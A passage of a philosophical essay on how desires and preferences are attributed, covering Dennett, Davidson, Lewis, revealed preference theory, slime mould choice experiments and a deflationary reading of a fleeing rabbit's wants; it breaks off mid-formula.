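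Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes asking instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is real, a short computer program should be enough to interpret the system this way.

Dennett's definition makes desires objective in one sense, because whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. But it does not show that desires cause anything. The alternation of black and white in a frame, for example, summarises where the dots are but did not cause them to be there. Someone who thinks that wanting to be safe made the rabbit run will therefore need more than a summary of its running.

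Dennett conceded that we would stop regarding some "people" as believers if we found that they were puppets under the remote control of Martians. Stich (2011) objects in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that the puppets' behaviour would be just as predictable from the intentional stance, so on Dennett's account we should still regard them as believers. A defender could answer that the best interpretation of the whole arrangement gives the desires to the Martians, because the puppets would do something else if the Martians changed their minds. This is a good answer for puppets, but it helps less with an imaginary machine that looks up every response in a giant table, since nobody else is operating it.

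### Solving for belief, desire and meaning

Davidson came to interpretation through language. In one of his examples, two friends watch a ketch sail past, and one of them says "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted yachts, but a yawl's smaller mast is further back. The speaker may have misjudged where the mast was, but if he had a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what his friend calls a ketch. His friend has to assume something about what he believes to work out what he means, and vice versa.

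Desire is a third unknown, alongside belief and meaning. Suppose a man buys a ticket that will win him a bicycle if it rains tomorrow. According to standard decision theory, the ticket's value to him is the probability he gives to rain multiplied by the value he puts on the bicycle. A probability of 0.2 and a value of 50 make 10, but so do 0.5 and 20. We therefore can't tell from his purchase whether he is keen on bicycles or fairly sure of rain. If he speaks a language we don't know, we can't find out by asking him either.

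Davidson proposed working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together, under the rule of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the obvious things around him, mostly consistent, and mostly sensible in his choices, and then looks for the combination that best fits everything he says and does. According to Beesley's *Making sense of reasons* (2011), Davidson's constraints on what an interpreter may assign come from formal decision theory and formal semantics. Davidson thought charity was required, because a creature that no assignment made largely reasonable would have no beliefs or desires. He also doubted that a creature without language could have any, which would rule out the rabbit. Dennett attributed beliefs and desires far more widely, applying his strategy even to clams.

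In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl. He asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, not how anyone could find this out in practice. He proposed that the right interpretation must make Karl's behaviour rational in the light of his beliefs and desires, and must give him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, considering the life he has led. Lewis's version of charity therefore allows for mistakes, because we should expect evidence that would have misled us to have misled Karl too.

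Lewis later argued that far too many interpretations fit the behaviour. Suppose a woman takes a sandwich out of the fridge and eats it. She may be hungry and believe that the sandwich is food, or she may have a basic desire for a saucer of mud and believe that eating sandwiches is the way to get one. Her action is equally rational on either reading.

Lewis gave a version of a general recipe for such readings in 1983. Let w be one complete way the world might be, C(w) the probability a person gives it, and V(w) the value she puts on it. Whether an act is rational for her depends on the sum of C(w) × V(w) over the possibilities in which she does it. Now take two possibilities in which she has the same evidence and behaves the same way, and swap both their probabilities and their values. The sum contains the same products in a different order, so it doesn't change. Enough swaps can turn an ordinary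 set of beliefs and desires into a bizarre one that fits everything she does equally well.

Lewis concluded that a charitable interpreter must also judge the content of beliefs and desires. The interpreter should favour attributing a basic desire for a long life, for example, over a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says that he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything, and argued that we could make no sense of this unless he could say what was desirable about it.

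The same rule excludes the reading on which the rabbit wanted to be caught. If it had wanted that, it must have believed that running to the burrow would get it eaten, and nothing in its life would have taught it that. Because a better interpretation is available, Lewis's view implies that the rabbit doesn't have this desire, not just that it probably doesn't.

The principle of charity should not rule out strange desires altogether, because some people have them. People with pica, for example, crave earth or clay. They look for it, eat it when they find it, and often say that they crave it. Attributing the strange desire to them fits this behavior much better than any ordinary interpretation does, whereas nothing the woman with the sandwich does suggests that she wants mud.

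### Adding feelings to the evidence

Robert Williams defends a current version of the view in *Affect, desire and interpretation* (2023). He argues that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalises how she is disposed to act, given her evidence. An interpretation does this better if it makes her beliefs and choices coherent, but also if it gives her beliefs that her evidence justifies and desires for things worth wanting. Her desires should also be in proportion. Someone may slightly prefer granary bread to white, but it would be unreasonable for that preference to be as strong as her preference for sitting in a warm room over being tortured to death.

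Williams is trying to explain how one person can want something more than another person does. Choices alone can't settle this. If the numbers u represent how much a person wants each outcome, then so do

u′ = a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all.

The expected value of every option changes in the same way, so their order stays the same. Someone who values running at 2 and television at 1 will choose running, and so will someone who values them at −8 and −9.

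Williams illustrates this with two characters, Bob and Bob*. Bob hates running and most other things, while Bob* loves running and most other things, each to varying degrees. They have led almost identical lives and would make the same choices, Bob by taking the least bad option and Bob* by taking the best. Williams thinks it obvious that Bob* wants to run more than Bob does. But his earlier theory implied that they want to run equally, since they have had the same evidence and the same things are worth wanting for both.

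He solves this by adding feelings to the facts that an interpretation has to fit. On his new principle, a rational person's pleasure at believing that something is so matches how much she wants it for its own sake. Bob feels displeasure where Bob* feels pleasure, so the best interpretation gives Bob* stronger desires. The principle requires only that pleasure and desire match. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering has no reason to start wanting it, and would do better to change the feeling.

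This change handles the case of Bob and Bob* only if their pleasures are comparable. Williams assumes that everyone's feelings lie on the same scale. A sceptic who doubts that we can compare desires will probably doubt this too. The change also moves Williams's account some way from Dennett's, since two people with the same dispositions to choose can now want different things.

### Whether it depends on who is looking

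Dennett holds that people are free to take the intentional stance or leave it, but how well it would work if they took it is an objective fact. This is his answer to the worry that a thermostat might have beliefs for someone who can't understand it without mentioning them, but not for a clever engineer who can. The stance works equally well on either person's thermostat. Similarly, he says that if two cultures attributed different desires to the same person, there would still be a fact about how well each set of attributions predicted what that person did.

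This shows that the success of any interpretation is objective, but it leaves open which interpretation is best, as one of Dennett's own examples illustrates. Jones and Brown are betting on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time, but has to work much harder for each bet. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no ground for saying that only one of them has the real pattern.

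If we define a desire as whatever the best interpretation assigns, then what someone wants can depend on how much accuracy we will give up for simplicity. This is a problem for the view, but a limited one, because in many cases one interpretation is best on any sensible trade-off. For example, the interpretation that a rabbit wants to stay alive is both simpler and more accurate than the interpretation that it wants to be eaten.

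### Bad arithmetic and spider collecting

A boy selling lemonade gives Stich two cents too little in change. An interpreter who assumed perfect rationality would have to conclude that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is a cheat. Stich assumes, as anyone would, that the boy is not yet very good at sums. Assuming perfect rationality causes similar trouble with desires. Smith buys a chocolate bar although he knows it will give him a week of painful hives. Brown spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider for his collection, although he dislikes hot weather and doesn't find spiders pretty. It would be odd to say that Brown *ought* to want the spider, but he clearly does want it.

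Dennett made two replies. In the stricter one, he compared ordinary mistakes to illegal moves in chess. If weak players make three illegal moves in an average game without noticing, we don't conclude that their version of chess permits three illegal moves. He thought that a theory of belief likewise should not have a permitted level of error, and that once errors become serious we should give up the intentional stance and look at how the system works. This doesn't fit the lemonade seller, because we can easily understand him as a boy who wants to give the right change and has got it wrong.

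Appealing to evolution doesn't rescue the strict reply, because natural selection favors useful beliefs, and some useful beliefs are false. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even though most are harmless.

In his other reply, which Stich quotes from a later paper, Dennett accepted that we learn a great deal from experience about how people actually think and what they want, and that we add this to a framework that still starts from rationality. On this view, an interpreter who has met a few collectors can easily make sense of Brown. This reply is much more believable, and it fits the idea that charity should make a subject *largely* reasonable.

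Stich would drop the ideal of perfect rationality. He thinks that we measure other people against ourselves, and that this is why familiar mistakes don't bother us while alien ones do. If a safety officer saw the red light flash and remembered that it meant he should evacuate the building, but never thought of doing so, we would look for a hidden motive. Comparison with ourselves explains our reactions better than the ideal does, and it is close to Lewis's rule of asking where Karl's evidence would have led us. It works less well for animals. Stich asks whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, or only that there is food there, and imagining ourselves in the frog's place does little to settle the question.

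### When two interpretations tie

Two interpretations of a person may tie for best. Dennett accepts this and thinks that when it happens, there is no further fact about which is right, just as there may be none about what someone believes while deceiving himself. Williams describes one way to deal with a tie, on which a person definitely has a desire only if all the best interpretations include it. If the best interpretations of a baby's crying were divided between milk and a cuddle, it would be indeterminate which he wanted. But it would still be true that he wanted someone to come, since both interpretations include that.

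Dennett expects serious ties between interpretations to be very rare for people. He borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A short message in cipher may have several solutions that make sense, but the longer the message, the less likely that two unrelated solutions will both work. People do and say so much that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if two quite different interpretations both fit a whole life.

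The comparison works only for *unrelated* solutions. Lewis's swaps and the pair of minus signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's example both turn the ordinary reading into a rival by a fixed rule. These rivals fit the behaviour just as well however long the record is, so only charity gives us grounds to reject them as worse interpretations.

Simple systems are more prone to ordinary ties, in which different interpretations fit equally well. A thermostat's control mechanism could work just as well for a water tank, and only its wiring connects it with heat. A rabbit does much more than a thermostat, but still far less than a person. The best interpretations of its behaviour probably all include a desire to get away from the fox, but perhaps only some include a desire to survive. In that case, an interpretivist should say that there is no fact about whether the rabbit wanted to survive.

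## Preference as what choices reveal

An interpreter who follows Davidson or Lewis has to work out a subject's beliefs and desires together, and needs charity to do it. The American economist Paul Samuelson hoped to avoid talking about the mind. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he proposed to "start anew" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and define preferences in terms of choice. On this view, someone prefers bread to cheese if she takes bread when she could have had cheese. A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer derives from such choices.

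Vilfredo Pareto had already argued that economists should use only rankings, because nobody could accurately measure the pleasure people expected from their choices. His successors in the 1930s agreed, but they still thought of a ranking as something in the consumer's mind. Samuelson wanted to drop that assumption too.

Samuelson seems to have softened his position later. Isaac reports in lecture notes on the theory that by 1947 Samuelson accepted that his approach and the older one could complement each other. Wong, in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that Samuelson ever completed the programme or that his contributions to it are consistent. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in eliminating mental states, but they kept the mathematics, which works equally well if preferences are in the mind.

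### Testing a shopper for consistency

Choices reveal a ranking only if they are consistent. Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese, and write (1, 2) for one loaf and two cheeses. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and she buys (1, 2) for 5, although (2, 1) would have cost only 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys (2, 1) for 5, although (1, 2) would have cost only 4.

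On Monday she could have bought (2, 1) and had money left for a little more of something, so it seems she ranked (1, 2) strictly higher. By the same reasoning, she ranked (2, 1) strictly higher on Tuesday. If more is always better for her, no utility function fits both purchases, because it would need both U(1, 2) > U(2, 1) and U(2, 1) > U(1, 2). Without this assumption, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a constant utility function fits any purchases, since someone who is indifferent between all baskets might buy any of them.

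The shopper may also have changed her mind overnight, or had guests on Tuesday who disliked cheese. Her two purchases show at most that no single ranking of baskets explains both.

Checking purchases two at a time is not enough. University of Wisconsin lecture notes give the example of rock, paper and scissors. Someone who picks paper over rock, scissors over paper and rock over scissors never reverses a choice between the same two things, but no ranking fits all three choices. The general test therefore looks for cycles of any length. Write x R y if the shopper bought basket x when y cost no more, and x P y if she bought x when y cost strictly less. Her purchases pass if they contain no chain

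x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ with xᴷ P x¹.

Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Anyone who maximises a utility function on which more is better will satisfy it, because otherwise the utility of x¹ would have to be greater than itself.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. He showed that a finite set of purchases passes the test exactly when they all fit some utility function that is continuous, always increases with more goods, and is concave (roughly, it favours mixed baskets over extremes). Dziewulski and colleagues infer that if the purchases fit any ranking in which every basket has a slightly better one close to it, they also fit a utility function with these three properties. No finite list of purchases at fixed prices could therefore show that a shopper's utility function lacked them.

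The proof also gives a way to build the function. If the shopper had bought (1, 3) on Tuesday, again for 5, she would have passed. She would have revealed that she prefers (1, 3) to (1, 2), but nothing in Monday's purchase conflicts with this, because (1, 3) cost 7 on Monday and she spent only 5. For a basket of b loaves and c cheeses, one function that fits is

U(b, c) = the smaller of b + 2c − 5 and 2b + c − 4.

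This gives (1, 2) a utility of 0 and (1, 3) a utility of 1. Any basket she could have bought for 5 has a utility of at most 0 on Monday and at most 1 on Tuesday, so she did as well as she could both times. The expressions b + 2c and 2b + c are the cost of a basket at each day's prices, so an accountant could construct this function from her receipts without knowing what she was thinking, or whether she was thinking at all.

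### Random shoppers and calculating leaves

With so few purchases, passing the test is weak evidence that a shopper has preferences. Suppose a shopper spends 5 each day but divides the money at random, with every affordable mixture equally likely and fractions of a loaf allowed. He contradicts himself only if he buys fewer than 5/3 loaves on Monday and fewer than 5/3 cheeses on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one third, so he fails the test one time in nine. The other eight times, a well-behaved utility function fits his purchases even though he has no preferences. More purchases at more varied prices would make it much harder for him to pass by luck.

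Collecting data on more shoppers does not help in the same way. Gary Becker showed in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that a crowd of people who buy at random will still obey the law of demand, buying less of a good when its price rises. Suppose each person has 10 to spend on loaves and cheeses, which cost 1 each. On average they buy five of each. If the price of a loaf doubles, each person can afford at most five loaves, and the average falls to 2.5. If everyone then gets another 5, just enough to afford the old average basket, the average rises only to 3.75 loaves.

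These averages are exactly what a single shopper would buy if she wanted to maximize the number of loaves times the number of cheeses. The crowd's average purchases would therefore pass Afriat's test however many prices an economist tried. The utility function would predict these purchases very well without describing anyone's preferences. Becker argued that economists can rely on the law of demand even if consumers are irrational. His result also means that consistent market demand is poor evidence that individual buyers choose consistently.

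Economists want to describe choices between risky options too, and for this they use what mathematicians call representation theorems. Such a theorem starts from conditions on a ranking. One is transitivity. Another is independence, on which someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a gamble that pays tea on heads and a biscuit on tails to one that pays coffee on heads and a biscuit on tails. If the ranking meets all the conditions, then there are probabilities P and utilities U such that the subject always ranks options by their expected utility,

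EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ) × U(A, Sᵢ),

where the Sᵢ are the ways the world might be and U(A, Sᵢ) is the utility of option A if the world is that way. In the standard versions there is only one such pair, apart from the choice of scale. This helps with Davidson's man who buys a ticket for a bicycle. One purchase could not tell us whether he was keen on bicycles or fairly sure of rain, but a complete ranking of bets on rain, bicycles and other things would.

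The theorem proves that we can describe the subject as maximising expected utility, but not that anything inside the subject calculates or represents expected utilities. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, distinguishes two views of utility numbers. On the formalist view, a utility function just redescribes a ranking. On the realist view, the strength of a preference is a psychological fact, and rankings are only evidence of it. The theorem is compatible with both views.

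Wedgwood also gives a deliberately silly definition of preference that meets the conditions, on which to "prefer" A to B is to expect more money from A. Ranking options by expected money is transitive and satisfies independence. But a sensible person often declines the option with the higher expected payout, for example when she buys insurance. So a ranking can satisfy the conditions without being the subject's preference ranking.

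Applying these theorems to animals raises a further problem. According to Wedgwood, every version requires a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects, which a rabbit, for example, has not made. Afriat's theorem needs only a finite list of purchases, but it covers choices among baskets of goods at known prices, not choices under uncertainty.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that even a complete ranking can be described in more than one way. In *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), he replaces each probability P by b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. If the man with the ticket thinks rain has a probability of 0.2, his b for rain is 2.8 and his b for no rain is 8.2. These add up to 11, more than the 10 for certainty, so b breaks the rules of probability. But if he decides by a rule that weights each outcome by (b − 1)/9,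 and he values the bicycle at 50, the ticket is worth (2.8 − 1)/9 × 50 = 10 to him, as before. Every other bet also keeps its value. We therefore cannot tell from his choices whether he has coherent beliefs and maximises expected utility, or has incoherent beliefs and combines them with values by a rule that leads to the same choices.

One could reply that b is only probability on another scale, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius are different scales for temperature. This seems right if a degree of belief is nothing more than whatever guides choices. But if degrees of belief are mental states that are more than their role in guiding choices, we would need evidence besides choices to find out which numbers describe them.

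The economist Milton Friedman cared only about prediction, so he had no need to examine what produced the behaviour. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as possible given the position of its neighbours, knew the relevant physics, and could move instantly to any free spot. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the sunny side. Friedman knew that leaves do not seek or calculate anything. They grow more thickly where there is more light, which produces much the same result as if they had calculated it. He thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they maximised profits.

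This is a good reason to use the hypothesis, but not to think that leaves have preferences. The hypothesis can also predict wrongly, because leaves can't really move. If someone turned a potted tree round in an afternoon, the hypothesis taken literally implies that the leaves would be on the sunny side again by evening. Anyone who knew how leaves grow would expect them to take much longer. For the same reason, an economist who wants to predict what a consumer will do under new conditions may need to know what goes on inside the consumer.

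### The last apple and Romeo's poison

Samuelson's definition also gives strange results for people who clearly do have preferences. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave several examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest wants an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. If there had been two, he would have taken one. A woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but she would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine.

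Both people violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a rule that theories of rational choice usually include. Under this rule, adding an option should not change how anyone ranks the existing ones. The guest takes nothing when there is one apple, but takes an apple when there are two. His choices make sense because he cares about manners as well as apples, and the available options determine which act is polite. The woman learns something about her acquaintance from the options offered. An observer could make both people consistent by redescribing the outcomes, for example by treating "taking the last apple" as different from "taking an apple", but an observer who may redescribe outcomes freely can make any behaviour consistent.

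The same act can also have different motives. A guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness and one who dislikes apples both take nothing. Elsewhere Sen contrasts someone fasting with someone starving. Neither eats, but only the person fasting could have eaten. An observer who records only what people do, and not what else they could have done, will miss this difference. Samuelson's theory includes the available options, so it can distinguish fasting from starving. It accounts less easily for the apple, because the observer needs to know about manners to understand why the second apple made a difference.

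The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo finds Juliet lying in a tomb, thinks she is dead, and drinks poison. In fact she is asleep, and he could have waited and lived with her. If choosing one thing when another was available means preferring it, Romeo preferred death to a life with Juliet, which is absurd. He chose death over what he thought was the only alternative, a life without her. The same problem arises with Sam, who swallowed the wasabi because he thought it was avocado.

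Brandom (2011) explains in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* that defining preference by choice also makes some kinds of irrationality impossible to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with A again and 30 cents less. We would naturally call her preferences irrational. But if preferences are by definition what a utility function measures, she has no preferences among these stamps, and lacking a preference isn't irrational. Similarly, if choice defines preference, a smoker who sincerely says he would rather not smoke can't be acting against his own preference, because lighting the cigarette settles what he prefers. Brandom thinks it is better to treat what people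 say as separate evidence of their preferences, which can conflict with what they choose.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whom Dietrich and List criticised, defend the economists in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They take an economic model to be only about choices, so they conclude that evidence about the brain cannot refute it. They apply the same approach to mistakes. American tourists in London sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that an economist can treat this as a limit on the strategies open to the tourists, without supposing that they want to be run over. An economist could likewise say that waiting until Juliet wakes was not an option for Romeo.

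This avoids the absurd conclusion, but waiting was not open to Romeo because he thought Juliet was dead, not because anything physical prevented it. Johanna Thoma accepts this point in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She argues that the objections about belief show only that economists need to refer to the mind in a limited way, by describing the options as the person choosing sees them. They can still hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices between those options. She thinks this keeps the approach's original appeal, since economists don't have to commit to any view about the mental process behind people's choices.

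Thoma's defence works well for shoppers, because we usually know how people see the things on a supermarket shelf, and we can ask them if we don't. It helps much less with a rabbit. The rabbit's run would reveal a different preference depending on whether it saw its options as the burrow and the open field, safety and danger, or only left and right, and we cannot tell from the run which of these it was.

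Like Dennett's patterns, a preference of Thoma's kind summarises the rabbit's choices without explaining what made it run. Many economists would be content with this limit, because they want to know how much bread people will buy at a given price.

### A slime mould and a third dish

Some biologists use a purely behavioural approach for creatures with no brain. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, defines a decision as selecting one of several options based on features the organism can perceive, and praises the definition for assuming nothing about the underlying mechanism. On that definition, it makes sense to ask whether a slime mould's choices pass the economists' tests.

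In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2011), Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman studied the choices of *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It creeps about in search of food and avoids bright light, which damages it. Latty and Beekman starved some of the moulds and fed the others, then cut pieces from them, each of which became a new individual. They offered the pieces oatmeal in three concentrations, each either in the dark or under a light, which made six options. A mould could touch each food on offer before creeping towards one, which took about a day.

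Most of the choices were easy to predict. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, the well-fed moulds chose the richest food in the dark most often and the weakest food in the light least often. The starved moulds tolerated light more readily if the food was rich.

Latty and Beekman offered slime moulds a dish with 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and one with 5 per cent in bright light. Yong reports in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* that the moulds chose each about equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a third dish, with only 1 per cent oatmeal, in the dark. The moulds mostly ignored it, but about 80 per cent of them now chose the 3 per cent dish and only about 20 per cent chose the 5 per cent dish.

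Accounts differ on which moulds changed their choices. Scientific American reports that starved moulds did, while Carleton University's *beware of the blob* reports that only moulds that weren't hungry did, and that the starved ones stuck to the richer food.

Whichever group it was, the shift is hard to fit with a fixed ranking. Suppose every mould had its own ranking of the dishes, and half of them put the 3 per cent dish above the lit one. Adding a third dish could draw some moulds away from the first two but none towards the 3 per cent dish, so that dish's share could not rise from 50 to 80 per cent. If every mould were exactly indifferent between the first two dishes, any split would be possible, but that would not explain why adding a dish that almost none of them wanted broke the tie so often in the same direction.

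Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, conclude that the slime mould compares the options in front of it and does not give each one a fixed value. Such effects also occur in people, birds and bees, but the slime mould shows that they don't depend on having neurons. Its body consists of parts that pulse rhythmically, faster when they touch food and slower in the light, and the whole cell flows towards the parts that pulse faster. Each part also responds to its neighbours, so it is not very surprising that a third dish affects how the mould responds to the other two.

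A choice that breaks the rule may still be sensible. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) gives a model in which an animal that gets food as fast as possible violates both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This can happen because the available options are evidence of what the animal is likely to find soon. Perhaps a second patch of food in the dark is a sign that there is more food in dark places nearby, and so less need to risk the light. Latty and Beekman's result does not rule this out, and if so, the mould's third dish would matter because of what it indicates, like the acquaintance's cocaine.

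An animal's condition can also change between tests. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that experimenters can explain a choice to a person but have to train an animal by letting it try the options repeatedly. If one set of options provides more food than another, an animal trained on it will be less hungry when the test begins. In their experiments with starlings, adding a poor third option changed the birds' choices, but the researchers traced the change to differences in the birds' state. A hungry starling and a full one may each choose consistently, and look inconsistent only when an observer combines their choices.

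A strict follower of Samuelson would have to say that the slime mould has no preference between the 3 per cent dish and the lit one, since no single ranking fits its choices. An interpretivist could say that it wants food and wants to avoid light, and that the third dish changed only how it traded one off against the other. But a plant's roots and shoots respond to food and light in roughly the same way, so the mould's choices give little reason to credit it with wants. We also have little reason to deny it wants just because its choices are inconsistent. Yong compares the moulds to a couple who find a £25 bottle of wine too expensive until a £1,000 bottle appears on the list, and nobody would conclude that the couple did not want any wine.

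## The rabbit that wanted only what it did

It is hard to find any preference that fits a slime mould's inconsistent choices. The deflationary reading has the opposite problem, because it fits whatever a system does. On this reading, a rabbit that ran from a fox into its burrow wanted only to make those movements, not to escape. Probably nobody believes this about real rabbits, but some of the obvious objections work only against a careless form of the reading, and the same problem arises when people seriously describe a consumer or a robot as maximising utility.

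### One act or a whole policy

On the single-act version, the rabbit wanted to do the very thing it did on one occasion. Call this morning's situation s*, and call what the rabbit did a*: it pushed off with its hind legs, swerved left at the bramble and went down the hole. Its utility function is then

u(s, a) = 1 if s = s* and a = a*, and 0 otherwise.

On the policy version, the rabbit wanted in every situation to do whatever its policy π prescribes there:

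u(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

| Situation | What the rabbit does | Single-act version | Policy version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox on the right (this morning) | Swerves left, goes down the hole | 1 for this, 0 for anything else | 1 for this, 0 for anything else |
| Fox on the left | Swerves right, goes down the hole | 0 for everything | 1 for this, 0 for anything else |
| Fox on the right, burrow flooded | Runs to the hedge | 0 for everything | 1 for this, 0 for anything else |
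| No fox | Eats grass | 0 for everything | 1 for this, 0 for anything else |

Neither function mentions safety, or anything else that the movements might lead to.

The ordinary reading can allow that the rabbit wanted to swerve left as a way of escaping. Someone who runs for a bus also wants to run, in the sense that she does it on purpose. The deflationary reading differs in claiming that the rabbit wanted *only* the swerve and its other movements, and not for the sake of anything else.

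### A want that cannot fail

Nora's desire for tea can go unsatisfied for many reasons, such as a broken kettle or an empty tin. A rabbit that wanted only what it did would always get what it wanted, even if a fox caught it. It would not have wanted to escape, and if it kicked in the fox's jaws, it would have wanted to kick.

The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) raises the same difficulty about people, in a critique of the view that ethics is about satisfying preferences. If we infer people's preferences from their behaviour without assuming some irrationality, we can't tell which preferences went unfulfilled. We could just as well say that everyone fulfils their preferences perfectly at every moment.

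A defender could reply that something can be a desire even if it can't be frustrated. Tomasik imagines giving everyone an additional preference that 2 + 2 = 4. Nothing could frustrate this preference, but it doesn't seem impossible for someone to have it.

The comparison is not very good, though. A person's preference that 2 + 2 = 4 is satisfied whatever they do. The rabbit's supposed want is always satisfied only because we choose it afterwards to match what the rabbit did. If the rabbit had swerved right, we would have said it wanted to swerve right.

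If the rabbit genuinely wanted to swerve left, it could fail to do so, for example if a snare caught its leg just before the bramble. A defender who accepts this is claiming that the rabbit was trying to make that movement, and needs evidence of the trying besides the movement itself. A defender who says instead that a snared rabbit wanted only to lie there and jerk its leg will say the same about anything that happens to the rabbit's body. On that view the snared rabbit is just as successful as the free one, which counts against both versions. That objection does not affect an economist who uses "preference" for a pattern in choices, but it shows that neither version attributes a desire in the ordinary sense, a state that the world can satisfy or frustrate.

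### If the fox had come from the other side

The single-act version makes no prediction for a morning when the fox came from the left, because its utility function gives 0 to every act the rabbit could have done then. Someone who thought the rabbit wanted to be safe would have predicted that it would swerve right and run for the burrow.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives a deliberately silly example of an interpretation with this fault. Suppose someone proposes a rule that if the wind blows in London, Santa Claus comes to New York, and if it doesn't, the Earth keeps orbiting the sun. The rule fits what happens on a windless day, but it would have been wrong if the wind had blown, so the fit gives us little reason to accept it. For this reason, the philosopher David Chalmers and others hold that a physical system carries out a computation only if it would also have carried out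 the other branches, given other inputs.

The essay shares Mark Bishop's worry about this requirement. Suppose a program that is supposed to be conscious runs on one fixed input, and we then delete every branch that this input never reaches. When the program runs on that input again, the computer goes through almost the same steps as before, so it seems odd that the deletion could make the program less conscious. A defender of the single-act version might similarly ask how a fox that never came could affect what the rabbit wanted this morning.

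This worry has some force for consciousness, which seems to depend on what is happening at the time, but much less for desire. Part of what we mean by saying that Janet craves a mango is that she would eat one if she had one. Even someone who thinks of a desire as an inner state expects it to affect what a person would do in situations that don't arise. The single-act version leaves out these other situations, and I see no way to fix it without adding them, which turns it into the policy version.

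This objection does not apply to the policy version, which correctly predicts what the rabbit does in every case, including the fox on the left and the flooded burrow. It may even fit better than the ordinary reading. If the rabbit sometimes freezes when running would be safer, a desire for safety predicts the wrong act, while π includes the freezing. Anyone who judged interpretations only by how well they fit actual and possible behaviour would have to prefer the policy version.

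### Explaining the act by the act

"She did it because she wanted to" is sometimes informative. If a woman jumps into a swimming pool, we learn from this explanation that nobody pushed her. But when we ask why the rabbit went down the hole, we already assume that nothing pushed it, so "because it wanted to go down the hole" adds no information.

A comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, makes this objection more exact. The commenter proposes finding an agent's goals by looking for a fact about the world that depends on what the agent does, and asking whether that dependence helps to explain what it did. The rabbit's safety is one such fact, because the rabbit will be safe if it goes down the hole and the fox will catch it if it stays in the field. Knowing this helps a great deal to explain what the rabbit did. If we replace safety with the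 act itself, we learn only that the rabbit will go down the hole if it goes down the hole, and will stay in the field if it stays in the field. Both statements are true, but neither helps us predict which it will do. The commenter concludes that an action cannot be its own goal, because the link between the action and itself is too trivial to explain anything.

The policy version only seems to escape this problem. Going down the hole conforms to the rabbit's policy, π, and staying in the field doesn't, but π is just a list of what the rabbit does in each situation. So "It went down the hole because that conformed to π" means that it went down the hole because that is what it does when a fox comes from the right.

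This is also why the policy version's perfect record doesn't help us predict the rabbit. To write down π for a fox on the left, we first have to find out what the rabbit would do, either by watching it or by asking what would keep it safe. In practice we would fill in most of π's table by assuming that the rabbit wants to be safe, even though on the policy version it wants only to follow the table.

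In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett notes that someone watching a hungry fox can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow" without knowing whether it will stalk, chase or dig. He accepts that each of these episodes may have a deeper explanation of its own, but the want unifies them. A policy only lists the episodes, so the explanation objection defeats the policy version as well as the single-act version.

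If the policy version is meant only to summarize what the rabbit does, and not to explain it, then adding that the rabbit wants to follow π is redundant, because π is already the summary.

### One reading for every system

Everything has a policy, even a rock, which does nothing in every situation. We can therefore credit the rock with wanting to do nothing, much as Dennett's lectern "wants" to stay where it is. If we attribute desires this way, rocks, rabbits and people all get exactly what they want, and calling something an agent doesn't distinguish it from anything else.

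The objection has to be that the recipe can produce a function to fit any possible behaviour. A critic can't object that the particular function it produces for this rabbit is compatible with any behaviour, because that function is precise and fits only creatures that behave exactly as this rabbit does.

Oesterheld handles this with Bayes' theorem. The probability of a utility function u, given a system, is proportional to

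P(system | u) × P(u),

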